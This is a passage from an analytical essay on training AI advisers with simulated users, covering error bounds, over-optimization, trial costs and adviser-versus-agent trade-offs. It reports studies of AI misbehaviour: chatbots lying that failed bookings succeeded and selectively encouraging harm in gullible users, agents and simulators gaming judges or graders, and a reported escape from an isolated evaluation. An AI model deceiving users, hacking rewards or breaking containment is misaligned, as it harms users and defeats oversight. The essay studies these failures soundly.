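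The human study included only the plainest role-player, and the more elaborate ones might have done better with people, as they did on WildBench. The researchers also trained only one assistant per simulator, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs. For judgment-support tools, the main limitation is that the study did not measure decision quality. Language models supplied the reward, and people reported which reply they preferred. The 58.1% win rate shows that conversational training can transfer, but a chatbot could win just as often by giving bad medical advice pleasantly. Shu and colleagues found that people could strongly prefer a set of hints that barely improved their decisions.

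### When role-play was enough

Training with a role-played simulator does sometimes carry over to people. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, taught an assistant to ask better questions before it generates an image. They began with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user that knew the full description but had instructions to reveal only what the assistant asked about. It then wrote its own description of the picture, and a language model checked how many hidden details it contained:

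reward = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details

If the assistant recovered six of eight hidden details, for example, it earned 0.75. On new pictures, with one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training improved the assistant's questions rather than its guessing.

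In a preregistered test, 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. They wrote the first request themselves and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. Conversation with the trained assistant brought the description 0.035 closer to the reference photograph on a standard similarity measure, compared with 0.018 for the untrained assistant. With the trained assistant, people also answered fewer questions (2.81 on average, compared with 4.90) and finished each picture sooner (in 440 seconds, compared with 534). But they read and wrote more in total, because the trained assistant's questions were longer.

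This simulator was not especially lifelike. The researchers also built an impatient version that stopped answering after a random number of questions, but training with it gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too. Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had said enough, and neither version was designed to do that. The gains may have carried over because the simulator only had to look up facts in a description and report them, much as a person does with a photograph in front of them. This result fits Lin and Tomlin's suggestion that a partial model of the user might be enough. The reward was also based on known details, whereas Suh and colleagues had relied on a judge's overall impression.

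*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with the writing study. It too used a role-played simulator, with a reward that combined task performance, efficiency and engagement. Suh and colleagues modelled their human study on its design. Yet in *CollabLLM*'s test with 201 people, training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The two projects used different assistants and rewards, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. *CollabLLM* still shows that gains from training with a role-played simulator can carry over to people.

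Laidlaw and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a model of the human player to train an assistant that helps with building in Minecraft, and people needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with it. The assistant places blocks itself, so it is closer to an agent than to an adviser. The image assistant is a borderline case, since the person supplies information and the assistant writes the final description. Neither study tested whether people can weigh advice and reject it when it is wrong. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop came closer, because people had to choose what to buy, though the choice was simple.

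### Simulators trained to behave like people

The newest methods try to improve the simulator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, point out that fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing one message, although the same person could have written many others. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a language model judge a user's past messages and two candidates for the next one, one real and one simulated. The simulator earns a higher reward the more the judge takes its message for the real one. The researchers capped the reward because early versions had learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

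They then asked 360 people to pick the real message. In chat conversations, people chose Turing-RL's message over the real user's 57% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulator may have learned what people expect a human to sound like. The simpler fine-tuned model that Turing-RL started from had already scored 49% in chat. That is about as well as a model can do on this test, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would take a doctor's advice. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with either simulator.

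In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) refined the description that tells a simulator whom to imitate. They simulated a conversation from the description, compared it with the real one, and used the differences to rewrite the description. Ten rounds raised the match between the two conversations, as rated by a language model, from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10.

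*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct attempt to supply the missing reward. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a thought and a rating from 1 to 5. The rating serves as the reward, without a separate judge. The rating is needed because a real user who finds an answer incomplete may just rephrase the question, and the rephrased question alone would give the training program nothing to score.

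WildChat does not record what its users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the private assessments for the training data. The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with those real users gave to 909 conversations. Rank correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40 for the three sizes of simulator, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-played versions of the same models. The simulators' ratings still miss most of what distinguishes a conversation that people liked from one they didn't.

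Assistants trained on these ratings satisfied 41.4% of WildBench's checklist items, up from 28.8% before training, and their training used less than half the computing power of a run with a separate judge. Assistants trained with a role-played simulator and a judge reached 39.8%, and those trained with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator and the same judge reached 40.6%. No people tested any of these assistants. The 0.8-point gap between the two simulators is much smaller than the 4.9 points that Suh and colleagues found in a similar comparison, where the role-player also started from a real first message. Naous and colleagues used smaller models for both the simulator and the assistant, which may account for some of the difference.

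Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built *MIMESIS*, the most elaborate of the new simulators. They trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on human conversations, then on a collection in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to reward 13 awkward habits found in real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify. On a test of how closely whole conversations match real ones, the larger model scored 94.0, and the best general model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6.

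Phan and colleagues also report that purpose-built simulators come closer than general models to the difficulty of real customers. On τ-bench, they report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks when leading general models played the customer, and in 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6% for a GPT-5.2 agent, so the comparison may mix two agents. If it does, some of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers.

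They then trained agents on interactive tasks and tested them on eight kinds of task, three of which were not used in training. In one version, a second model turned the simulator's private thoughts into short coaching notes on each of the agent's replies, and training gave more weight to the words the agent would have favoured had it seen the note. The notes help identify which part of a reply went wrong, which a single score for the conversation cannot do. The average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, 29.5 with MIMESIS, and 31.1 with MIMESIS and coaching.

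Agents trained with MIMESIS did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine simulated users that were new to them, so the advantage doesn't depend on one simulator. But all nine were language models, and gains with simulators may not carry over to people. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a plain role-player also improved with new simulators, yet people liked it no better than the untrained one.

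## Does simulation solve the verification problem or move it?

Only a trial with people could show whether the agents trained with MIMESIS serve them better. The same goes for every other simulator, which suggests an objection to the whole approach:

1. A reward from a simulated user is only as good as the simulator's model of people.
2. Training produces advice unlike the advice on which developers checked that model.
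3. Only new trials with people can show whether the model still holds for the new advice.
4. The cost of verification, which the simulator seemed to remove, therefore returns.

The first three claims are mostly right, but the conclusion is too weak for tasks without known answers. It is too strong for tasks with known answers, because checking a finished tool takes far fewer people than scoring every draft.

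### How far a wrong simulator can mislead

The value formula puts a limit on the damage that a simulator's mistakes can do. Let S(a | x, e) be the predicted probability that someone takes action a after reading advice e on case x, and let P(a | x, e) be the real probability. Then:

predicted value − real value = Σ [S(a | x, e) − P(a | x, e)] × U(a, y)

If every utility lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when U is 1 for each action whose probability the simulator overestimates and 0 for the rest. It then equals the sum of the overestimates, which statisticians call the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. Both sets add up to 1, so the underestimates have the same sum and the limit applies in both directions. A policy, meaning a trained model's way of writing advice, produces many pieces of advice on many cases. Averaging over all of them gives:

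|estimated value − real value| ≤ average total variation distance

In the headache example, the decision predictor gave probabilities of 0.5 for resting at home, 0.3 for booking an appointment and 0.2 for going to hospital. If the real probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. With utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1, the predicted value is 0.32 and the real value is 0.22, so the error is as large as the bound allows. If the real probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is still 0.1 but the error is only 0.04, because the misplaced probability is between resting and booking, whose utilities differ by 0.4, rather than between resting and hospital, whose utilities differ by 1.

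A developer mostly wants to know whether one policy beats another. Suppose the simulator estimates that 50% of people decide correctly under the old policy and 62% under the new one, and that each estimate is within 5 points of the truth. The real figure is at most 55% for the old policy and at least 57% for the new one, so the real gain is at least 2 points. If the estimated gain were 8 points instead of 12, the new policy could really be 2 points worse. These worst cases occur when the simulator underrates the old policy by 5 points and overrates the new one by 5. If it overrates both by 5 points, the errors cancel and the estimated gain is exactly right.

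GRPO requires even less of the simulator, which only has to get the differences between drafts for the same case right, because only those affect the advantages. Shu and colleagues checked this by comparing the share of readers who chose "AI" under two different lists of hints for the same text. Their predictor's estimate of the difference between the two shares was off by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 for a rule that always predicted no difference. The improvement is small, but with about four readers per list, chance alone would produce an average error of roughly 0.2.

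Training with this predictor still helped people considerably, although the predictor put pairs of lists in the right order only 64.1% of the time. Random ranking mistakes tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent mistake, such as giving a higher score to any list that quotes the text, adds up because it keeps pushing the model in the same direction. The predictor also ranked the finished policies in nearly the same order as the human results. It put HD-RL first and the policy trained on a language model's decisions second, but reversed the other two, whose real scores differed by only 0.4 points.

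Li and Yin also got useful results from rough predictors. They fitted each one to the decisions of 42 to 80 people, and the predictors got 65% to 79% of decisions right. The least accurate one predicted whether people would call a piece of text biased, and explanations adjusted with it still made people's judgments more accurate. So the first premise is true, but a simulator can mispredict people's decisions and still improve the advice they get.

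### Errors grow with the length of a conversation

The bound above covers a single response to a single piece of advice. In a conversation, an early mistake by the simulator can lead to exchanges that would never have happened with a person. The standard result about this is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It shows that a sufficiently accurate model of an environment gives a nearly correct value for every policy over a fixed number of steps. In their version for average rewards, doubling the number of steps cuts the model's permitted error to a quarter.

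For a chatbot, the environment is the user, and each step is one reply and the user's response to it. The original lemma assumes that a policy depends only on the current state, but a chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on the full history.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case by tracking how much the real and simulated futures overlap. If the total variation distance is at most 0.05 at every step, at least 95% of the overlap survives each step. After T responses, at least 0.95^T of it remains. When the only reward is the value of the final decision, the largest possible error is therefore 1 − 0.95^T:

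| Simulated responses, including the decision | Largest error in the estimated value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points |
| 3 | 14 points |
| 5 | 23 points |
| 10 | 40 points |
| 20 | 64 points |

If the user instead rates every reply from 0 to 1 and the reward is the total, the error at first grows roughly with the square of the number of replies. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the standard result. The older formula gives a maximum error of 2.25 after 10 replies and 61 after 50, but an error of 61 is impossible because the total reward can't exceed 50. Lobel and Parr's formula gives 1.98 and 31.5.

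Their worst case is a world where one wrong step can't be undone. For example, a real patient might close the chat after a confusing reply, while the simulated patient keeps talking. Patients can repair many misunderstandings by saying "that's not what I meant", so errors should grow more slowly in most conversations. Even so, the lemma is a reason to prefer decision predictors over simulators that hold whole conversations. HD-RL predicted only one response, so its errors could not compound.

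### Training changes which errors matter

Lobel and Parr also show that if a simulator's estimate is within 5 points of the true value for every policy, the policy that looks best in simulation is at most 10 points worse than the best available. The estimate must be that accurate for every policy training could reach, including ones that write advice no person has ever read. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma in terms of the simulator's average error over the situations the policy itself produces in simulation. Errors in other situations do no harm, but training changes which situations arise.

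Selection alone inflates the reward. Suppose a model writes eight equally good drafts and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring draft will be overrated by about 14 points on average. If the drafts also vary in real quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring draft will, on average, score about 20 points above the mean but be only about 10 points better. As training continues and the drafts become more alike in real quality, errors account for more of the remaining differences in score. This is one way over-optimization can follow a period of real improvement.

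*LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for customer-service agents, shows the full rise and fall in one experiment. An agent talks to a simulated customer and edits a database, and a program compares the final records with the correct ones. The researchers trained one agent with a simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, set to give very predictable replies, and another with the same simulator set to vary its wording. They tested both agents with a different simulator, GPT-4.1.

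The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training, but when GPT-4.1 played the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high throughout. The agent with the varied customer earned less in training but held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the other. The same kind of database check scored both tests, so a faulty final check can't explain the gap. According to the paper, the first agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from one particular simulator.

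High scores in simulation do not always come from such tricks. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a model wrote strategies for simulated rule systems and a simulator worked out the results. The researchers then showed the model 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, and asked which plan the simulator would score higher. The model could not reliably tell, and the researchers take this as evidence that it had not simply learned what the simulator scores highly. Human annotators also considered the simulator's interpretation of the strategies reasonable in 115 of 128 judgments. The prediction test is limited because a model can acquire a habit that raises its scores without being able to report it. But the test is easy to run, and it would be a warning sign if a model passed it easily.

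### Manipulated users

The best-known evidence that training on simulated people goes wrong comes from a study that used a different kind of reward, a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on this feedback. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see that it failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

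The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in data from ordinary safety training, which made little difference even when it supplied up to 75% of the training examples. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk people out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The harm also appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers let one of the trained models reason in private before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

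These experiments show more about the choice of reward than about errors in a simulator. Williams and colleagues simulated users who reward harmful replies, and a perfect model of such users would reward those replies too. If the chatbot were rewarded for decision quality, it would get no reward for a false confirmation, because the user would end up without a ticket. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, but they argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of users gives such feedback.

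Their finding about minorities of users is also a serious problem for decision-quality rewards. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Suppose a simulator is perfectly accurate about 98% of patients and completely wrong about the other 2%. Its average total variation distance is at most 0.02, which would count as excellent, but training could still exploit its mistakes about the 2% if their messages distinguish them from other patients.

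An ordinary trial would probably miss the damage. If all of those patients switched from right decisions to wrong ones, overall accuracy would fall by 2 percentage points. With accuracy near 60%, a trial would need about 9,400 decisions under each version of the chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Testing vulnerable groups separately would require far fewer decisions, but the developer would have to know which groups to test.

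A more accurate simulator doesn't protect people from a bad target, and it may increase the harm. Li and Yin used the same predictors to help people and to mislead them. The helpful version's target combined the AI's recommendation with a person's independent judgment, a combination that was generally more accurate than either alone. In the harmful version of an income-guessing task, the target was that every man earns more than $50,000 a year and every woman earns less. Both versions required the altered explanation to keep supporting the AI's original recommendation, so there was no obvious contradiction to reveal the change.

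The harmful explanations made people's errors significantly more unequal between groups in the tasks on income, reoffending and biased text. The biased-text predictor, which had the lowest accuracy, worked for both purposes. Verifying that a simulator predicts people well is therefore not enough, because a developer can use an accurate predictor to pursue any target.

### Simulators that fool their judges

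Some developers train the simulator by reinforcement learning, with a language model judging how human it seems. The judge's scores then need verification too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), simulators learned to get higher scores from a small judge model by writing implausibly long replies, repeating recent messages and using parentheses to fit in several alternative answers. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but introduced others. All the tricks worked less well on a stronger judge that the researchers had not used in training.

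*OdysSim* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a family of models trained to simulate people. Penalising the tricks that a detector caught cut the rate of detected tricks from 20–25% to almost zero. Some of that fall could be due to tricks that the detector no longer recognises. Wang and colleagues warn that their simulators, too, may learn to exploit their judge's blind spots.

Developers can avoid this regress by fitting the simulator directly to what people did. HD-RL's predictor learned from recorded choices, so at that level it didn't rely on a judge that could be fooled. The advantage of predicting behaviour is that experiments can check the predictions. A developer can observe whether a reader chose "human" or "AI", but nobody can directly observe how valuable a piece of advice is.

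### Substitutes for new trials

One way to reduce a simulator's errors without recruiting more people is to average several predictors, as Shu and colleagues did with five small networks. If the five estimates for a list of hints differ widely, the list is probably unlike anything in the networks' data, and a cautious developer could use the lowest estimate instead of the average. But all five networks learned from the same decisions and from text processed by the same language model, so they can easily all make the same mistake.

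Another safeguard is to penalize the model for drifting from its original way of writing. This limits the error and the benefit equally. Suppose the new policy's advice overlaps 90% with the original policy's, and the simulator's average distance from people was 0.03 on the original advice. Even if the simulator is completely wrong about the new tenth, the average distance can't exceed 0.13. But changing a tenth of the advice also can't raise the share of correct decisions by more than 10 points, so a drift limit alone isn't enough to prove that any of the gain is real. HD-RL used both safeguards, and its forecast was still 7.5 points too high.

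Testing with a simulator that wasn't used in training is more informative. In *LOGIGEN*, it exposed a failure that didn't show up with the training simulator. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with a role-player did much worse with a new simulator, which pointed to the same problem as the human study.

However, a new simulator catches only mistakes that it doesn't share with the old one, and language models may share many. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models that received advice from another model while they navigated websites, chose among online listings and reviewed code. Without advice, the models succeeded in 67% to 74% of tasks on average. Malicious advice cut their success rate by 40.6 points, and all six were easy to mislead. Yet when the researchers first asked them to rate the advised action, the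 models could generally tell good advice from bad. If real patients are warier of bad advice than these models, a developer could test a chatbot on simulators built from all six and get the same wrong result each time.

Training the simulator better might help more than adding simulators. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that the simulation lemma is already nearly as tight as it can be, so improvements have to come from better simulator training. It proposes a minimax objective, which aims to keep the worst error small instead of the average one. For advice, that would mean concentrating on writing styles a policy could exploit. Such training still needs some record of how people respond to those styles.

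The third premise therefore still holds. These methods reduce the number of trials or help a developer decide when to run one, but none of them can show how people will respond to unfamiliar advice.

### Choosing what to test on people

Kearns and Singh described a systematic way to alternate between a model and the real world. Their algorithm counts a state as "known" once it has tried every action there often enough to predict the results. It treats all other states as a dead end with no reward. It then computes two plans, one that earns as much reward as possible within the known states and one that leaves them as quickly as possible. They proved that either the first plan is close to the best possible or the second has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state, and so of learning more about the environment.

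A developer of medical advice could copy the idea. The simulator would give no credit for an unfamiliar style of explanation until patients had read some examples, and the developer would recruit patients for the styles that looked most promising. But the mathematical guarantee would not carry over. The number of visits the proof requires to each state grows with the fourth power of both the number of states and the number of steps, and two patients rarely have exactly the same conversation. Kearns and Singh leave to future work very large problems, in which a model must generalize from one state to another.

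A simulator that is too inaccurate to train the final policy can still help choose experiments. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, for a class of problems with a simple hidden structure, training policies to explore in simulation and then using ordinary learning in the real world can require exponentially less real data than either copying a policy straight from the simulator or learning without a simulator. The paper's tests used robots, and people change their behaviour in ways that a robot arm doesn't, but the same approach would suit advice. A simulator could narrow thousands of possible explanations to twenty varied ones, and a trial with patients could choose among those.

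### What a check costs

The objection's conclusion depends on how many people the new trials require. Estimating a policy's accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 385 independent decisions. Estimating the difference between two policies equally precisely takes about 770 on each. Training needs far more data because every draft must be scored, and a single HD-RL run used 27,120 scores from the predictor. A trial can be much smaller because it needs only an average for the finished policy.

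Shu and colleagues collected more decisions than the minimum, 3,779 on HD-RL's hints and 11,774 across all four trained models, partly because each participant judged several texts, so the decisions were not fully independent. Even 3,779 is only 14% of the number of scores in one training run. Once the developer has collected the data for the predictor, five runs with different settings, each ending in a comparison of two policies, would need about 7,700 new decisions. Showing every draft in those runs to one live reader would need 135,600.

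Those five runs can share a predictor because they all start from the same model. It is harder for one predictor to cover runs that each continue from the last, because the advice moves further from the original data every time. But the developer can add data from the trials to the next predictor's training data. The 3,779 decisions on HD-RL's hints, for example, show how people respond to the style that the old predictor overrated. The next policy will then need a new test, because a predictor can't be fairly tested on decisions it has learned from.

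A trial with a few thousand patients may cost very little per user if the chatbot goes on to advise a million about headaches, much as one drug trial serves everyone who later takes the drug. But the result can go out of date. Patients may learn to skim a familiar style of warning, and a chatbot that adapts to each user may write advice that the trial never covered.

For tasks with known answers, then, developers still need to check results with people, but in an occasional trial instead of on every draft. They could not easily show people 25,000 drafts each time they adjusted a setting, but they could test the best two or three policies.

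### Agents have flawed checks too

Real automatic checks have gaps, and agents find them, as Xiaomi's did with the pytest fault. The objection is therefore unfair if it compares simulated users with a perfect check. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a more direct form of cheating by letting a coding model alter the system that grades it, so that the model can earn high scores for wrong solutions. The researchers chose this setup to make cheating easy to study, and they note that a developer could restrict access to the tests.

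Restricting access is not always easy. Robinson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, which were supposed to be isolated from the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that serve people also need simulated users for training. The *LOGIGEN* agent over-optimized despite an exact database check, because its customer was a language model. The distinction between verifiable and unverifiable rewards therefore applies within agent training too.

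Simulation can make training on advice almost as fast as training on code, but developers will still find and repair faults more slowly. When a coding agent exploits a test, an engineer can read the logs, fix the test and rerun the tests within hours, without involving anyone outside the company. A chatbot that exploits a simulated patient may produce a transcript that looks like good advice. Developers can see the fault only when real patients respond differently, and repairing it requires more data on real patients' decisions, which can take months to collect.

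### When the right answer is late or missing

Everything so far assumes that someone knows the right answer, y. Neither a simulator nor a trial of people's responses can supply it. For the authorship of a Reddit post, y is known in advance, so a trial measures decision quality directly and quickly. For a written medical case, y comes from a panel of doctors, and a trial would not reveal their mistakes.

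A developer working with real headache patients can verify within a day whether they followed the advice, but may wait weeks to verify whether they were right to. Rare conditions make verification harder still. If one headache in a thousand comes from a bleed, a trial with 4,000 patients will include about four bleeds, far too few to compare two policies on the cases that matter most. Written cases can include as many bleeds as the developer likes, but their readers are not in pain or frightened, as real patients may be.

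When a nurse asks a chatbot whether to leave for law, waiting to see what happens won't settle the question. A trial might show that 40% of nurses who read the chatbot's advice apply to law school, and a simulator might predict that figure perfectly, but the developer still wouldn't know whether 40% is too many. If the developer rewards the chatbot for applications anyway, they have chosen a career for other people, and a more accurate simulator will only make the chatbot better at steering nurses into it. More trials can't fix this, because they show how nurses respond to the advice, and the developer needs to know how many should apply. A trial can still check how well informed the nurses' choices are.

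## Would equal trainability reduce the pull toward autonomy?

If simulated users made advisers as easy to train as agents, developers would lose one reason to prefer agents but keep others. Some of those reasons might even grow stronger, because simulators also improve agents, and because a developer who can score advice can often build a system that makes the decision itself instead of advising a person.

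### Simulated users train agents too

An agent that books flights has to find out where the customer wants to go, so its developers also need simulated users. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight training environments for such agents. A language model plays the user, while fixed rules track the agent's progress and award points. The agent can talk to the user, search for information or submit an answer. One environment, TauGym, adapts τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with people. There, the agent asks for the customer's details, looks up the available tools and then carries out the request itself.

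Qian and colleagues first trained small models to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. They then trained the models using GRPO, with the open model Qwen3-32B playing the user. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.29 to 0.53, while GPT-4o scored 0.44. On TauGym, the small model completed 33 of the 165 test tasks, up from about 6.

The best results came from a score that gave more credit for early progress. If rewards shrink by a tenth with each turn, an agent that finishes a task on the second turn earns 0.9, and one that finishes on the sixth earns 0.59. The small model averaged 0.53 with this kind of score and 0.47 with a simple sum of rewards. Training with this score teaches the agent to need less of the person's time, which would probably suit a busy customer, but an adviser trained the same way would hurry people towards a decision.

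The simulated user in Qian and colleagues' guessing game did not have to be very realistic, because a program checked the final guess and the simulator only had to answer truthfully. GPT-4o, which played the user in their tests, mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". When people replaced it, they treated the game as a joint effort and gave fuller clues, and the small model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. Real users are not always easier, since Zhou and colleagues' agent did worse with people than with most simulators. A simulator for training an adviser also has to misread and ignore advice the way people do, so simulators will probably become good enough for agents before they are good enough for advisers.

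One of the eight environments, PersuadeGym, has no right answer to check. The agent earns points only by changing the simulated user's mind, whether or not its claim is true.

Simulators could still narrow the gap between advice tools and agents, because they help advice tools more. Many agents already have a score to train on. Advice tools could improve faster than before while agents also learned to handle conversations that people handle now.

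### The answer that scores advice can train a decision-maker

The value formula requires true answers, and a developer who has them can leave out the reader, let the model choose the action and reward it with U(a, y). This is simpler because the developer doesn't have to build a simulator, and no reader can misunderstand the model. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, people with the best hints were right 63.8% of the time, while a model trained on the same labels was right 85.6% of the time on its own.

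In medicine, the difference between AI and an unaided doctor can be just as large. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, explains that its "orchestrator" uses a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, orders tests, revises its hypotheses and orders more tests if needed.

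Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The cases were simulations, so the system did not face patients who forget symptoms the way Bean and colleagues' participants did. The comparison also left out teams of specialists.

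The evaluation did not include physicians who had MAI-DxO's advice, which is the important omission for judgment support. They might have scored well below 83% by rejecting correct diagnoses, or above it by catching some of the errors. Microsoft's planned study at a Boston hospital may not settle this either, because patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently.

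MAI-DxO's lead does not show how much training on known diagnoses would add. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier version that coordinated off-the-shelf models and raised their accuracy by 11 points on average. OpenAI's o3 working alone reached 78.6% accuracy with estimated medical costs of $7,850, while the orchestrated system reached 79.9% with estimated costs of $2,397. If coordination can achieve this much, a hospital could be tempted by a system that decides on its own even without doing any training itself.

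### If the simulator chooses as the person would

Where the right answer is known, developers have little reason to replace real patients with simulated ones after training, even if the simulated ones were good enough to train on. A faithful simulator copies people's mistakes, so a developer who wanted an automatic decision would use a more accurate model instead.

The idea is more tempting for choices without a right answer, such as a nurse's decision about moving into law. If a simulator can predict what the nurse will choose after reading good advice, the nurse could apparently skip the reading. But a simulator can be perfect for training and still be a poor substitute for any one person. Suppose that 40% of nurses who read a piece of advice choose law and 60% stay, and the decision predictor gives exactly those probabilities. If it drew each nurse's decision at random in the same proportions,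 it would agree with the nurse's own choice this often:

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%

A predictor that always chose nursing would agree 60% of the time. To do better, it would need facts about the individual nurse, such as their savings, their children's ages and how much they dislike night shifts.

People's private knowledge is therefore an obstacle to replacing them, but an agent can ask for much of it. MAI-DxO already asks about a patient's history, and *UserRL* includes a travel environment that trains agents to draw out the user's preferences. Values are harder to collect, because people may not know them in advance. A nurse might discover how much they care about status only when they compare two actual job offers, so an interview beforehand would miss it however good the questions were.

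Even a predictor with all this information would lack the authority to decide. A hospital that could predict with 99% accuracy which patients would agree to an operation would still have to ask each patient. If the main reason for asking were the 1% of wrong predictions, consent would matter less each time the predictions improved, and few patients would accept that. Similarly, nobody proposes cancelling elections when polls are accurate.

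This reply protects the person's right to decide, but not necessarily their part in the thinking. A doctor who is required to approve each diagnosis can sign whatever the system produces, and a developer can sell an autonomous agent with a signature box at the end. The value formula would not distinguish this from a doctor reasoning through the diagnosis, because U(a, y) depends on the action and not on who chose it or why. A developer who wants people to decide for themselves has to measure separately whether they do.

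### When another minute of human time adds value

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's production function, Y = f(K, L), gives performance for a computing budget K and L minutes of human time. The person's gain from the AI system is f(K, L) − f(0, L), while the gain from keeping the person involved is f(K, L) − f(K, 0). In Shu and colleagues' experiment, readers did over 13 points better with the hints than without them, but still more than 20 points worse than the AI system alone.

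The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also recommends reporting the marginal value of human time, ∂f/∂L, which is the change in performance from one more minute. If Y is the probability of a correct decision, an extra minute is worth paying for when:

value of a correct decision × ∂f/∂L > cost of the minute

In a constructed example, a system alone diagnoses 83% of cases correctly. A correct diagnosis is worth £500 more than a wrong one, and a doctor's time costs £2 a minute:

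| Doctor's time per case | Correct diagnoses | Value of the improvement | Cost of the added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | – | – |
| 2 minutes | 85% | £10 | £4 |
| 10 minutes | 86% | £5 | £16 |

The hospital should pay for two minutes but not for ten. If the system improves to 92% alone and the same two minutes add only half a point, they are worth £2.50, which is less than they cost, so the hospital has a reason to remove the doctor. If the developer had instead trained the system to show doctors where it was likely to be wrong, two minutes might have added four points, worth £20. Training an agent raises f(K, 0), while training an adviser can raise the value of each human minute. Equal trainability would make the adviser a practical option, but the hospital would still compare the totals for the two systems.

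The doctor's two minutes can also do harm. If the doctor sees the system's diagnosis and sometimes overrides it, then:

team accuracy = system's accuracy + share overridden × (doctor's accuracy on those cases − system's accuracy on those cases)

A doctor can be much less accurate than the system overall and still improve its results, provided the doctor is more accurate on the cases they override. If the system alone is right in 83% of cases and the doctor overrides it in 10%, accuracy rises to 85% when the doctor is right in 60% of the overridden cases and the system was right in 40%. If the doctor instead overrides 10% at random and is right in 36% of them, accuracy falls to 78.3%.

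### When teams beat both of their members

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI teams performed worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone, as reported in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026). That average covers older AI systems and may hide tasks on which teams did well. But stronger systems don't obviously help, since they leave fewer mistakes for a person to correct.

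Chess is a discouraging precedent. According to *Cyborg evals*, computers had overtaken the best human players by 2005, but a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone until about 2007. Whether teams had any advantage from 2010 to 2017 is disputed, and they have had none since. Chess differs from many medical and career decisions, though, because players have no private information about the board and nobody minds if a computer chooses the move.

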